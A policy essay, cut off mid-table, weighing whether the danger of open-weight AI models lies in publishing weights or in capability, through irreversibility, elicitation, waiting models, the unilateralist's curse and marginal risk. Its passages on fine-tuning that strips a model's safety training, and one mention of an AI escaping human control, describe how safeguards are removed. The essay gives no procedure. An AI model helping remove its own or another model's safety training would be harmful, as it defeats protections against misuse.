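# Releasing open-weight AI models: is the danger in the release or in the weights?

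## What is released when model weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's R1. A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on servers its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through an app, a website or an API (an interface for requests from other software). Some people who worry about open-weight models think the danger lies in publishing the weights, which nobody can reverse and which may encourage others to publish too. Others think it lies in what a model can do, whoever holds it.

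### Weights, data and code

Weights are numbers, hundreds of billions of them in a large model. A language model converts the text it receives into numbers, combines these with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training runs the model over a vast amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more likely. What the model learns about chemistry, French or computer programming is spread across these numbers. Weights are expensive to produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

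A developer who publishes a model's weights may still withhold its training data and code. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard by a researcher who helped build the OLMo models, reserves "open source" for models released with all three, such as OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia. Most well-known "open" models don't meet that standard. Someone who has only the weights can run the model and alter it but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. These limits matter a great deal to scientists but much less for misuse, since the weights are what a person needs to repurpose a model. For that reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) bases its proposals for regulating releases on the weights.

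Open weights also come with licences, some of which allow nearly any use while others set conditions. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, asks companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement above a $20 million threshold, and Meta attaches a list of forbidden uses to Llama. Lambert notes that courts have tested few of these terms. Özcan and colleagues doubt that the terms restrain determined users, and cite allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes that Meta's licence prohibits.

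### Degrees of access

There are several arrangements between a model that nobody outside the company can access and one that anybody can copy. The table follows the scale in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with OLMo added as the example of full openness.

| Access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted app | Use the model inside one application | Midjourney v7 |
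| API | Send requests from other software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a version further without receiving the weights | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study how the developer made it, within licence limits | BLOOM |
| Fully open | All of this without restrictions on use | OLMo |

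Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples, usually to suit a model to a particular job. In hosted fine-tuning, a customer supplies the examples, the developer trains the model on its servers, and the customer uses the result through the API. Even this access can weaken a model's safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a closed model's protections, but adds that doing so is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public.

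Developers can also limit who has access. They may offer a model only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked, or they may choose a staged release, which widens access in steps and leaves time for testing between them. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Security partners first examined the model in controlled settings, then the company widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so it is partly a developer's description of its own conduct. The staged release gave Z.AI time to find problems, but the weights of GLM-5.3 are now as public as those of a model released all at once.

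### Safety training and external safeguards

Developers protect a model in two quite different ways, and only one of them survives a download.

The first is safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Like the rest of training, it adjusts the weights. The developer rewards refusals, or supplies examples of them, until the model is likely to refuse a request for, say, a nerve agent recipe. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, so it is released with them. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further to comply with such requests, and experiments have shown that this often takes little effort.

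External safeguards operate outside the model. They include filters that screen questions and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, identity checks, and bans. Anthropic, for instance, automatically screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. These safeguards are separate programs and company procedures, so they are not in the file that a user downloads.

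Suppose someone asks for help writing malware. On a closed service, a filter may block the request before it reaches the model. If it gets through, the model may refuse. If the model answers, a second filter may catch the answer, and the company may later notice the attempt and close the account. Of these safeguards, only the model's refusal remains in a downloaded copy. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data also still works after release, because it keeps the knowledge out of the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend such filtering, so they slightly overstate the case when they describe safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after release.

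A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up four powers, which Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats as the real boundary between closed and open models. It can no longer monitor use, so it cannot spot abuse or trace an incident back to a person. It cannot update the model for all users at once, as the host of a closed model can, and can only offer a corrected version and hope that people install it. It cannot revoke access. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but copies on private machines remain. Finally, it cannot ban users, because they have no accounts.

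The contrast between open and closed models is less sharp in practice. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can filter requests and ban customers much as a closed developer does. Closed developers see the requests that reach their servers but often little of what happens afterwards. Still, an open release guarantees that anyone who wants to avoid supervision can do so if they have the means to run the model themselves.

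### What a downloader still needs

The largest models need expensive hardware to run. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which makes a model available, from access, which depends on whether a person can use it. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill 810 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone occupy eleven chips, and very long inputs require a twelfth. At early-2025 prices of roughly $25,000 each, twelve chips cost about $300,000, excluding servers and electricity. Storing each parameter less precisely, in a single byte, reduced this to eight chips and about $200,000. Retraining the whole model takes about 3.25 terabytes of memory, far more than running it.

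Few people would pay this, but few have to, because they can rent the chips by the hour. Smaller models, including an 8-billion-parameter one that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1, run on a personal computer. Large models have also become easier to run. In October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has about twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that it runs on two Mac Studios, Apple's desktop workstations.

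Using published weights also takes skill. Tse and colleagues sort potential users into four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools and published tricks, skilled developers who can fine-tune a model on one machine, professional teams who can retrain and re-engineer it, and well-resourced actors with computing power and data comparable to the original developer's. They conclude that the risk of misuse of the very largest open models comes mainly from the last group. But their own analysis weakens this conclusion, because a capable team needs to strip the safeguards only once and can then publish the altered version for ordinary users to download.

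### The case for openness

People disagree about releasing weights because doing so has benefits. In July 2026 a group of technology companies urged the US government not to restrict open weights, in an open letter reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Nvidia and Meta. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they sell closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that this left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline.

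The letter's signatories stress cost. They argue that a company should be able to use a cheap specialised model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for frontier problems. Lambert cares most about research, because he sees openness as the foundation of scientific progress and education, and so of long-term safety. Some research requires the weights themselves, such as tracing how a model arrives at its answers. Solaiman and colleagues argue for local hosting on privacy grounds, because it lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Local hosting also guarantees that the model will not change or vanish when a provider updates it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasises customisation for uses that commercial developers may neglect, such as minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute,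 a policy organisation, regards preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models.

Several of these advocates have something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Lambert puts commercial self-interest first in his own list of reasons people support openness. Anthropic has an interest on the other side. The benefits of openness are plausible, but their size is largely a guess. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models and had to infer it from older work on open-source software, which by one study's estimate will contribute about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run.

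Some of these benefits could survive a more restrictive policy. Vetted researchers can study weights under supervision, and competition among closed services can lower prices. Privacy and independence are harder to preserve because they depend on the developer giving up control. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep its records from the developer, but a criminal can hide requests in the same way.

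### Two claims about the danger

The first of the two views introduced at the beginning, the *release thesis*, is that publishing weights is itself a source of danger, partly independent of the model's strength, because nobody can undo it and one release may make the next more likely or easier to defend. The second, the *capability thesis*, is that danger depends on what the weights enable, so a weak model is harmless however its developer publishes it, while a strong one is dangerous even if its weights stay private.

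Let H(c, open) be the expected harm from publishing a model of capability c, including harm from later releases that its publication encourages, and let H(c, closed) be the expected harm from keeping the same model closed. The release thesis implies that H(c, open) is noticeably larger than H(c, closed) even when c is low. The capability thesis implies that the two are close at every level of capability and that both rise with c. An intermediate position is that the gap is negligible for weak models and widens as they get stronger.

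| Model | Release thesis | Capability thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, open | Some danger: no recall if tests missed something, and a precedent for bolder releases | Harmless |
| Strong, open | Dangerous, because nobody can supervise or withdraw it | Dangerous, because of what it can do |
| Weak, closed | Harmless | Harmless |
| Strong, closed | Much safer, so long as the developer keeps control | Still dangerous |

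DeepSeek's small model for personal computers could stand in the first row, and Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from the public over cybersecurity concerns, in the last. Under the capability thesis, such a withheld model is still a concern because users may trick it through its interface, its owner may misuse it, or somebody may steal its weights. A thief would then have everything that a download provides. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no known, publicly confirmed cases of such a theft as of December 2025, but AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A defender of the release thesis can reply that a release makes the weights available to everyone, not only to a thief.

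Hardly anyone holds only one of the two theses. Özcan and colleagues support the release thesis when they stress that open weights have "no undo button", yet they tie the serious risks to advanced capabilities and leave small models largely alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the irreversible spread of risks as a shared international concern, which presupposes that there are risks to spread. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a position close to the capability thesis in July 2026, when he rejected a ban on open-weight models as a category and called for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. But he also raised a concern about release, writing that it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to open weights or to monitor their use, as *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*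 (2026) reports.

A strong open model is dangerous under both theses, so a disaster involving one would not by itself decide between them. One would also have to ask whether the same model would have done comparable harm behind an API. Weak open models offer another test, because they should cause trouble if the release thesis is right but not if the capability thesis is. The answer matters for policy because, if capability is all that counts, every model of a given strength should face the same tests. Tse and colleagues instead want open-weight models to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones, which makes sense only if release adds a danger of its own.

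## Two arguments against the release itself: it cannot be undone, and others will follow

On 29 September 2023 protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop publishing the weights of its language models, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation". The organiser, Holly Elmore, objected that Meta, unlike other leading AI companies, planned to keep publishing weights, according to the notice in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). The protesters' phrase combines the two arguments for the release thesis, that a mistake is permanent and that one release may lead to others.

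*Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, a call to join the protest, described Meta's existing models as "fundamentally unsafe". One commenter on it, however, wrote that the biggest problem was Meta continuing its open-release policy with more powerful models. Another doubted that releases by a company trailing its competitors did any net harm. IEEE Spectrum's report on the protest, excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*, also gave the opposing view that only an open approach can make the technology trustworthy.

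In November 2023, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made a fuller case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accept that openness has so far done much more good than harm in most software and AI. But they expect some models in the near future to be so capable, for instance at helping non-experts obtain biological weapons, that developers should not publish them, "at least initially". They treat irreversibility as a reason for special care with strong models, not as an objection to every release.

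### Why nobody can undo a release

Copies spread fast, even when the developer tries to limit them. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that the weights leaked and that anyone could soon download and alter them. A deliberate release leads to many more downloads. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) showed 410,074 downloads in a month and linked to 37 compressed versions of the model. One person can download a file many times, so this isn't a count of users, but a recall would have to reach every copy that anyone kept.

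The developer also cannot fix a published model by publishing a better one. Ordinary open-source software has less of this problem. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) describes how the team behind Drupal, the website software that Buytaert founded, handles a security flaw. The team keeps the flaw private while it prepares a repair, then announces the repair and tells site owners to upgrade. Site owners have good reason to upgrade, because the flaw exposes them to attack. But a flaw that allows misuse is what makes a language model useful to people who want to misuse it, so, as Seger and colleagues point out, they have an incentive to refuse every safety improvement. Honest users may also keep the old version if they have built a working product on it.

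Buytaert supports open weights but calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release. Buytaert answers that other people retain control after the developer has lost it. Whoever builds a product on a model decides which data it can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records. These controls do a lot to prevent accidents but very little to stop someone who builds a system to cause harm, because that person also chooses the permissions.

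### How old weights gain new abilities

A permanent release is harder to accept because a model's abilities can grow after publication, as people keep finding better ways to draw them out. This is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, better tools and further training.

The most that anyone can get a given set of weights to do depends on the methods known at the time. Useful methods accumulate, so this maximum can rise but has no reason to fall. A test before release can at best estimate the maximum at that point, but the harm depends on what people can get the weights to do for as long as copies exist. Developers can test both closed and open-weight models again when methods improve. If the result is alarming, the host of a closed model can withdraw it, but the developer of an open-weight model can only warn people.

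GLM-5.3 shows how large the rise can be. Developers first train a base model on text, then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions, write working programs and complete long tasks. GLM-5.2 had been public since about June when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that the two share a base model and that the company attributed the gains to post-training. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Scores on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled. Z.ai, which built the base model, writes on the model card that this ability "developed faster than we expected".

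Someone who assessed GLM-5.2 in June would therefore have badly underestimated what its base model could support by August. But Z.ai did the further training with its own data, staff and computing power, and few misusers have anything comparable. So the example shows that further training could produce these abilities, but not that an amateur could have done it. Nobody needs to repeat the work now, since the weights of GLM-5.3 are public too.

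Some improvements are much cheaper. When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, there were no good public recipes for training a model to reason at length before answering. By February 2025, researchers had published a set of only a thousand worked solutions that anyone could use to train an older model to do this. AI is also beginning to do post-training. PostTrainBench, a test on Z.ai's card, requires an AI agent to improve a base model by training it further. GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 on it, against 31.7 for GLM-5.2.

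Old weights can also become easier to run. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article by the Italian security firm noze, mentions a program called colibri that runs the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 on about 25 gigabytes of memory. The program is slow because it fetches parts of the model from disk as it needs them, but it lets more people use the same weights. A model's score can also depend heavily on how it is tested. In an example from the same article, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.45 per cent of a collection of known software flaws when the testers gave it the least information about them, and 17.12 per cent when they gave it the most.

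Later elicitation matters less once a better open-weight model is available, because a misuser will usually take that one instead of improving an old one. It matters most when the supply of new open models stops. If governments banned further releases, the best model already public would become the natural starting point for everyone outside the large companies. People would put their effort into improving it, and the ban could not return the public to the abilities it had when the ban began.

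### What waiting is worth

Economists assign a value to delaying an irreversible choice, such as releasing a model's weights, when waiting will bring information. Waiting keeps an option open, and a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out the value of that option.

Suppose releasing a model yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 0.1 probability that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it does harm of 150. Releasing now is worth 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 5, so a developer who compares this only with never releasing will release the model. But the developer can also wait for one period, learn whether the model is dangerous, and release it only if it is safe. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit and keeps the second with probability 0.9, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 4 more than releasing now.

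| Choice | Result if the model is safe (probability 0.9) | Result if it is dangerous (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now | 20 | 20 − 150 = −130 | 5 |
| Wait, release only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Release now, recall after one period if dangerous | 20 | 10 − 75 = −65 | 11.5 |

The last row describes a release that the developer can reverse, as with a closed model, and assumes that half the harm occurs before the recall. Releasing at once is then better than waiting, and remains better as long as less than two thirds of the harm occurs before the recall. So in this example the only reason to wait is that open weights cannot be recalled, as the release thesis requires.

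The example assumes that benefit and harm can be measured in the same units, and that the harm is the same whether the release comes in the first period or the second. It also assumes that a benefit now counts as much as a benefit later, that the only loss from delay is one period's benefit, and that testing removes all uncertainty.

If the benefit per period is b, the probability of danger is p and the harm is H, waiting gains pH − (1 + p)b. In the example this is 15 − 11 = 4. If the worst harm were 100 instead of 150, it would be 10 − 11 = −1, and the developer should publish immediately. Irreversibility therefore counts less against releasing a weak model than a strong one. Neither can be recalled, but waiting is not worth the lost benefit when there is little harm to avoid. This favours the intermediate position described earlier, in which release adds a danger that grows with capability.

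The assumption of perfect testing is the hardest to defend. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month Anthropic acknowledged that, after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If testing misses a share m of the dangerous models, the gain from waiting falls to 4 − 14m, which is negative when m exceeds about 29 per cent. A developer with tests that poor would do better in this example to publish at once than to wait, test and trust the result. If the test is useless, a developer who has already waited should never publish, because only one period's benefit remains to set against the same expected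 harm. Waiting helps only if the developer learns something from it, and later elicitation makes learning harder, since a test in the second period cannot measure what people will get the weights to do in the tenth.

Now suppose a rival will publish an equivalent model at the start of the first period with probability q, whatever the developer does. If the rival publishes, the world gets the benefits and the harm anyway, so waiting is worth 5, the same as releasing. If the rival does not publish, waiting is worth 9. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 4(1 − q), which is 2 at q = 0.5 and 0.4 at q = 0.9. This assumes the two models are perfect substitutes, so a second release adds neither benefit nor harm.

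On these assumptions the gain never becomes negative, but a company may also lose customers by waiting. If those customers are worth 1 on the same scale, the company should wait only when q is below 0.75. Buytaert proposes a similar legal test, under which a government should block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier, and that the block would reduce the danger rather than just move access to another country or distribution channel. Buytaert found no public evidence as of July 2026 that any open-weight model had met the first condition.

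### One developer out of ten is enough

The more developers have equivalent models, the higher q is likely to be, even if each developer is careful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose ten developers each have a model that would do more harm than good in public hands, and each has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging this and publishing it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40 per cent. In general, with N developers who each err with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

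In the paper's model, every agent wants the best for society and is as likely to underestimate the value of the action as to overestimate it, so the result doesn't depend on selfishness or recklessness. Suppose the true value is −1 and the agents' random errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 per cent with four agents and 82 per cent with ten. The most optimistic agent determines whether the action is taken, and the highest estimate in a large group is usually too high.

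One of the paper's historical examples bears on both arguments in this section. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly expecting that "a few rabbits could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Only one person had to think it was a good idea for the introduction to happen, and nobody could remove the rabbits afterwards.

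Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this situation become less willing to act alone, whether by pooling their evidence, deferring to others, or correcting for their own likely optimism. To make that correction, a developer would estimate the value of the release assuming that everyone else in the same position had decided against it. Under one set of assumptions in their paper, each of two agents should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, where the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1.

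The curse describes AI companies only partly. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release, as the curse requires. But companies also publish for profit, which raises p above what honest error alone would produce. Their errors are also not independent, because they use many of the same tests and read the same research. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a release would be 5 per cent instead of 40, but all ten would publish whenever one did.

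By the same formula, if one of the ten developers decides never to publish, the chance of a release drops only from 40 to 37 per cent. If a common standard halves every developer's chance of error, the chance of a release drops to 22 per cent. The curse is therefore a much stronger argument for shared rules than for restraint by a single developer.

The unilateralist's curse can also count against restriction. Bostrom and colleagues show that the same mathematics applies when any member of a group can block something good, as with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. If ten authorities could each forbid a harmless release, and each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so, at least one would block it about 40 per cent of the time. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply, notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

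### How one release could lead to others

The precedent argument is that one release changes the probability of the next, contrary to the assumption so far that developers decide independently. This could happen in three main ways.

The simplest way one release leads to another is imitation. A company sees that a competitor has published its weights, gained users and suffered no penalty, and does the same. The earlier release may also make the later one cheaper, because developers can study the published model or build on it. Volokh (2003), in the law article *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, uses the term "cost-lowering slope" for cases where one decision makes a later one cheaper. The article's main example is gun registration. Confiscating guns is expensive while the government doesn't know who owns them. A register lowers that cost, so some voters who opposed confiscation as impractical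 may come to support it.

People who depend on open weights have something to lose from restrictions. Firms build products on the weights, universities teach with them and hobbyists write tools for them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes*, an instalment of the same law-blog article, describes decisions that change the political balance. For example, if a country gives the vote to immigrants who are not yet citizens, they may then vote for more immigration. A widely used open model creates supporters of open models in a similar way. Nvidia, for one, has a commercial interest in open models and signed the 2026 letter against restricting them.

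Law can preserve what the other two processes have created. If open models are already common when legislators write the rules, they may exempt all open weights because the models they know about seem harmless. A much stronger model can then qualify for the same exemption. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* explains that people also tend to assume an existing rule has good reasons behind it. They may then accept other proposals based on the same reasons.

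"Precedent" has its strict meaning only in law. Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States must often follow earlier decisions, and Schauer stresses in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* that this binds even a judge who thinks the earlier decision wrong. In private life, people can normally change their minds unless somebody has relied on what they did before or has come to expect it again, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. Meta's publication of Llama therefore did not oblige anyone else to publish anything, or Meta to continue. It could influence later decisions only through people's expectations, interests and habits.

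The reason a developer gives for a release may matter as much as the release. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* explains that a decision usually "sets a precedent" for another when the justification for the first would also justify the second. Suppose a company says it published a weak model because tests found no dangerous abilities. That reason would not justify releasing a model that failed the tests, whereas the claim that everyone has a right to the best AI would justify releasing any future model, however dangerous. But the attitudes that form after a decision depend on the reasons people think were behind it, and the public may forget the careful testing and remember only that the company published the model.

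### When a slippery-slope argument holds

The precedent argument is a slippery-slope argument, a type that logic textbooks often list as a fallacy. Mayo, in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, considers this a mistake, since people make sensible arguments of this type all the time. For example, eating one potato chip does no harm, but a person who knows that one usually leads to more may be wise to refuse it.

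Mayo builds on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who distinguished the "instant case", the decision at hand, from the "danger case", the later decision that people fear. Here the instant case is the release of a weak model, and the danger case is the release of a model that could help kill thousands of people. Someone making a slippery-slope argument concedes that the instant case is acceptable in itself but claims that accepting it makes the danger case more likely. A critic who thinks Llama 2 was already too dangerous to publish is therefore not making a slippery-slope argument. Mayo adds that there must be intermediate steps between the two cases. AI releases provide many, because each new model is usually only somewhat stronger than the last, and a developer can always point this out to defend the next release.

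The strength of the argument depends on how much a release raises the probability of a later dangerous one, and on how much harm the dangerous one would do. Suppose releasing a weak model has a benefit of 2, and a later dangerous release would do harm of 150. If the weak release makes the dangerous one 1 percentage point more likely, the expected added harm is 1.5 and the weak release is still worthwhile. If the increase is 2 points, the expected added harm is 3, which outweighs the benefit. No one can measure a release's effect on other people's decisions to within one percentage point, so people who agree about everything else can disagree about precedent.

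Naming the mechanism, as Volokh does, is a better method than guessing the number. His article lists six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation, including changed attitudes, political momentum and cheaper searches. Only two seem fairly plausible to Volokh, and both involve registration making confiscation cheaper or legally easier. The same method applies to model releases. "Others will follow" becomes an argument only when it identifies who would act and why, as in "firms will build on this model and then lobby against limits on its successors."

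Anyone may be able to see the difference between a weak model and a strong one, but for Volokh the question is whether other people are likely to draw the line there. If everyone had unlimited time and stable, consistent preferences, a policy that was unpopular today would stay unpopular after a first step towards it. Real voters and officials are busy and rely on rules of thumb, so small steps can lead them to accept a policy they would have rejected if it had been proposed all at once. The claim is only that the first step makes the later one more likely, not inevitable, as Rizzo and Whitman point out in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*.

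Schauer was more sceptical, writing that many such claims exaggerate the risk and that those who make them must supply evidence. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, quotes this passage and adds the objection that when a second decision follows a first, the two may simply have a common cause. If Congress required people to buy health insurance and later required them to buy broccoli, an existing enthusiasm for such requirements might explain both. Similarly, several companies may publish weights because they all want developers to adopt their products, and would have done so whichever went first.

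Even supporters of slippery-slope reasoning find this hard to answer with evidence. Volokh notes that confiscation followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia, but admits that no one can be sure registration helped cause it. We would need to know what would have happened without registration.

By these standards, dependence is the most convincing of the three routes. It has a clear mechanism and doesn't require anyone to confuse a harmless model with a dangerous one. Even so, a firm that relies on a weak open model has a stronger interest in keeping that model legal than in seeing more dangerous ones published. The legal route depends on how the exemption is drafted, since an exemption for open weights would cover dangerous models unless it ended at a certain level of capability. Imitation is the least certain route because it is hard to distinguish from shared motives.

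### Objections and replies

A released model keeps its abilities after newer models overtake it. This weakens one objection to the irreversibility argument, that permanence matters little because today's leading model will be ordinary in a year. Weights that can guide someone through making a pathogen will still be able to do so in ten years, and perhaps better if people find new ways to draw out their abilities. The objection is stronger in computer security, where defenders repair the flaws that an old model can find. If a model's risk falls with age, that is also a reason to delay its release. Seger and colleagues expect some models that are too risky at first to become safe to publish later, as society becomes more resilient and protective methods improve. Newer models also change how much risk an old one adds, which makes that added risk harder to measure.

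Another objection is that closed weights may not stay private. LLaMA's weights leaked after a restricted release, and a better-protected model might be stolen. Competitors can also copy part of a closed model's ability by distillation, training another model on its answers. If the weights will leak anyway, withholding them only delays the harm and gives up the benefit of release.

This matters mainly as a question of degree. In the example above, a theft that ends in publication has the same effect as a rival's release, so q should include its probability. That probability reduces the value of waiting but doesn't remove it unless the leak is certain. If a thief keeps the weights secret, the public gets the harm and none of the benefits, but even if the thief is dangerous, far fewer people have the weights than if they were published. Distillation takes skill, computing power and many questions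 to the original model, which its host has a chance to notice. The LLaMA leak did not convince everyone that restriction was pointless. Guzman reports that some advocates of open research expected it to push developers into establishing safeguards, while most large companies kept their models closed.

Withholding can also do permanent damage, which the simple example leaves out. A university that cannot study a model this year does not get the year back. Customers who commit to a closed service may find it hard to leave, and a few companies may gain an advantage that later openness doesn't undo. If waiting causes a lasting loss of L, its gain in the example becomes 4 − L, so a modest lasting loss is enough to reverse the conclusion. Volokh identifies a related loss, which occurs when people reject a good first step only because they fear a bad second one.

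The usual reply is that wrongly withholding a model is easier to correct than wrongly releasing it, because a developer can publish the weights later but cannot recall them. Publishing later would not, however, recover the missed research or lost market position. Seger and colleagues try to reduce these losses through staged release, supervised access for researchers and auditors, and a public voice in how companies develop AI. These measures would help a scientist much more than a hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines so that its records stay there.

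One objection to the precedent argument is that rivals act for their own reasons. A Chinese company that wants foreign customers, or an American one that wants to weaken a competitor's closed product, may publish regardless of what others have done. This is the common-cause problem in practice. A defender can answer that companies rarely have only one motive, and that an earlier release may decide the matter for a company that was inclined to publish but feared criticism. This is plausible, but it needs evidence that particular decision-makers would have chosen differently without the earlier release.

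LaFollette argues more generally, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, that even when a slippery slope argument is sound, there is usually a better one that captures the same insight. For AI, the alternative would be to oppose the dangerous release itself when somebody proposes it, which would be preferable if opponents could count on winning. But if earlier releases have by then given thousands of firms a reason to resist restrictions, or have led to a law that exempts all open weights, opponents will find it harder to win.

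Finally, a precedent can lead to more caution. Volokh accepts that a first step sometimes makes the second less likely, as when gun registration prompts gun owners to organise against further controls. An open model that caused a visible but limited disaster could lead governments to restrict stronger ones. Even without a disaster, other developers could copy Z.ai, which held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety tests.

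Other companies could also copy only the part of Z.ai's example that suits them. They could cite it as a precedent for testing a model before publishing the weights, or for publishing the weights of a capable hacking model after two weeks. Z.ai's precaution was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* comments that the launch lent credibility to both sides of the debate about open models with advanced hacking skills. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills approach the state of the art.

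## Measuring what a release adds to existing risk

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, several closed models were already better at hacking, so the danger its release added depends on what attackers could do without it. The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. If criminals would do 80 units of damage a year without the new model and 83 with it, the marginal risk of releasing it is 3 units a year.

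The difference has to be an absolute amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks. Measuring the difference also requires an existing level of harm to compare with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes estimating this level first, from historical rates, case studies and expert opinion, and then estimating how much language models add. This works for hacking or fraud, but not in the same way for an AI system escaping human control, because that has no historical rate.

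### Six steps from a threat to an estimate

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to estimate marginal risk. The analyst starts with a specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, because a word like "cyberattacks" covers too many different things to assess together. The analyst then describes how much of this harm people already do without open models, and what already protects against it. The next step is to present the evidence that open models increase the harm. Finally, the analyst considers how easily society could build new defences, and lists the assumptions behind the assessment. The paper applies these steps to two threats.

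| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers, from lone hackers to state teams, search for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools for this | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images of women |
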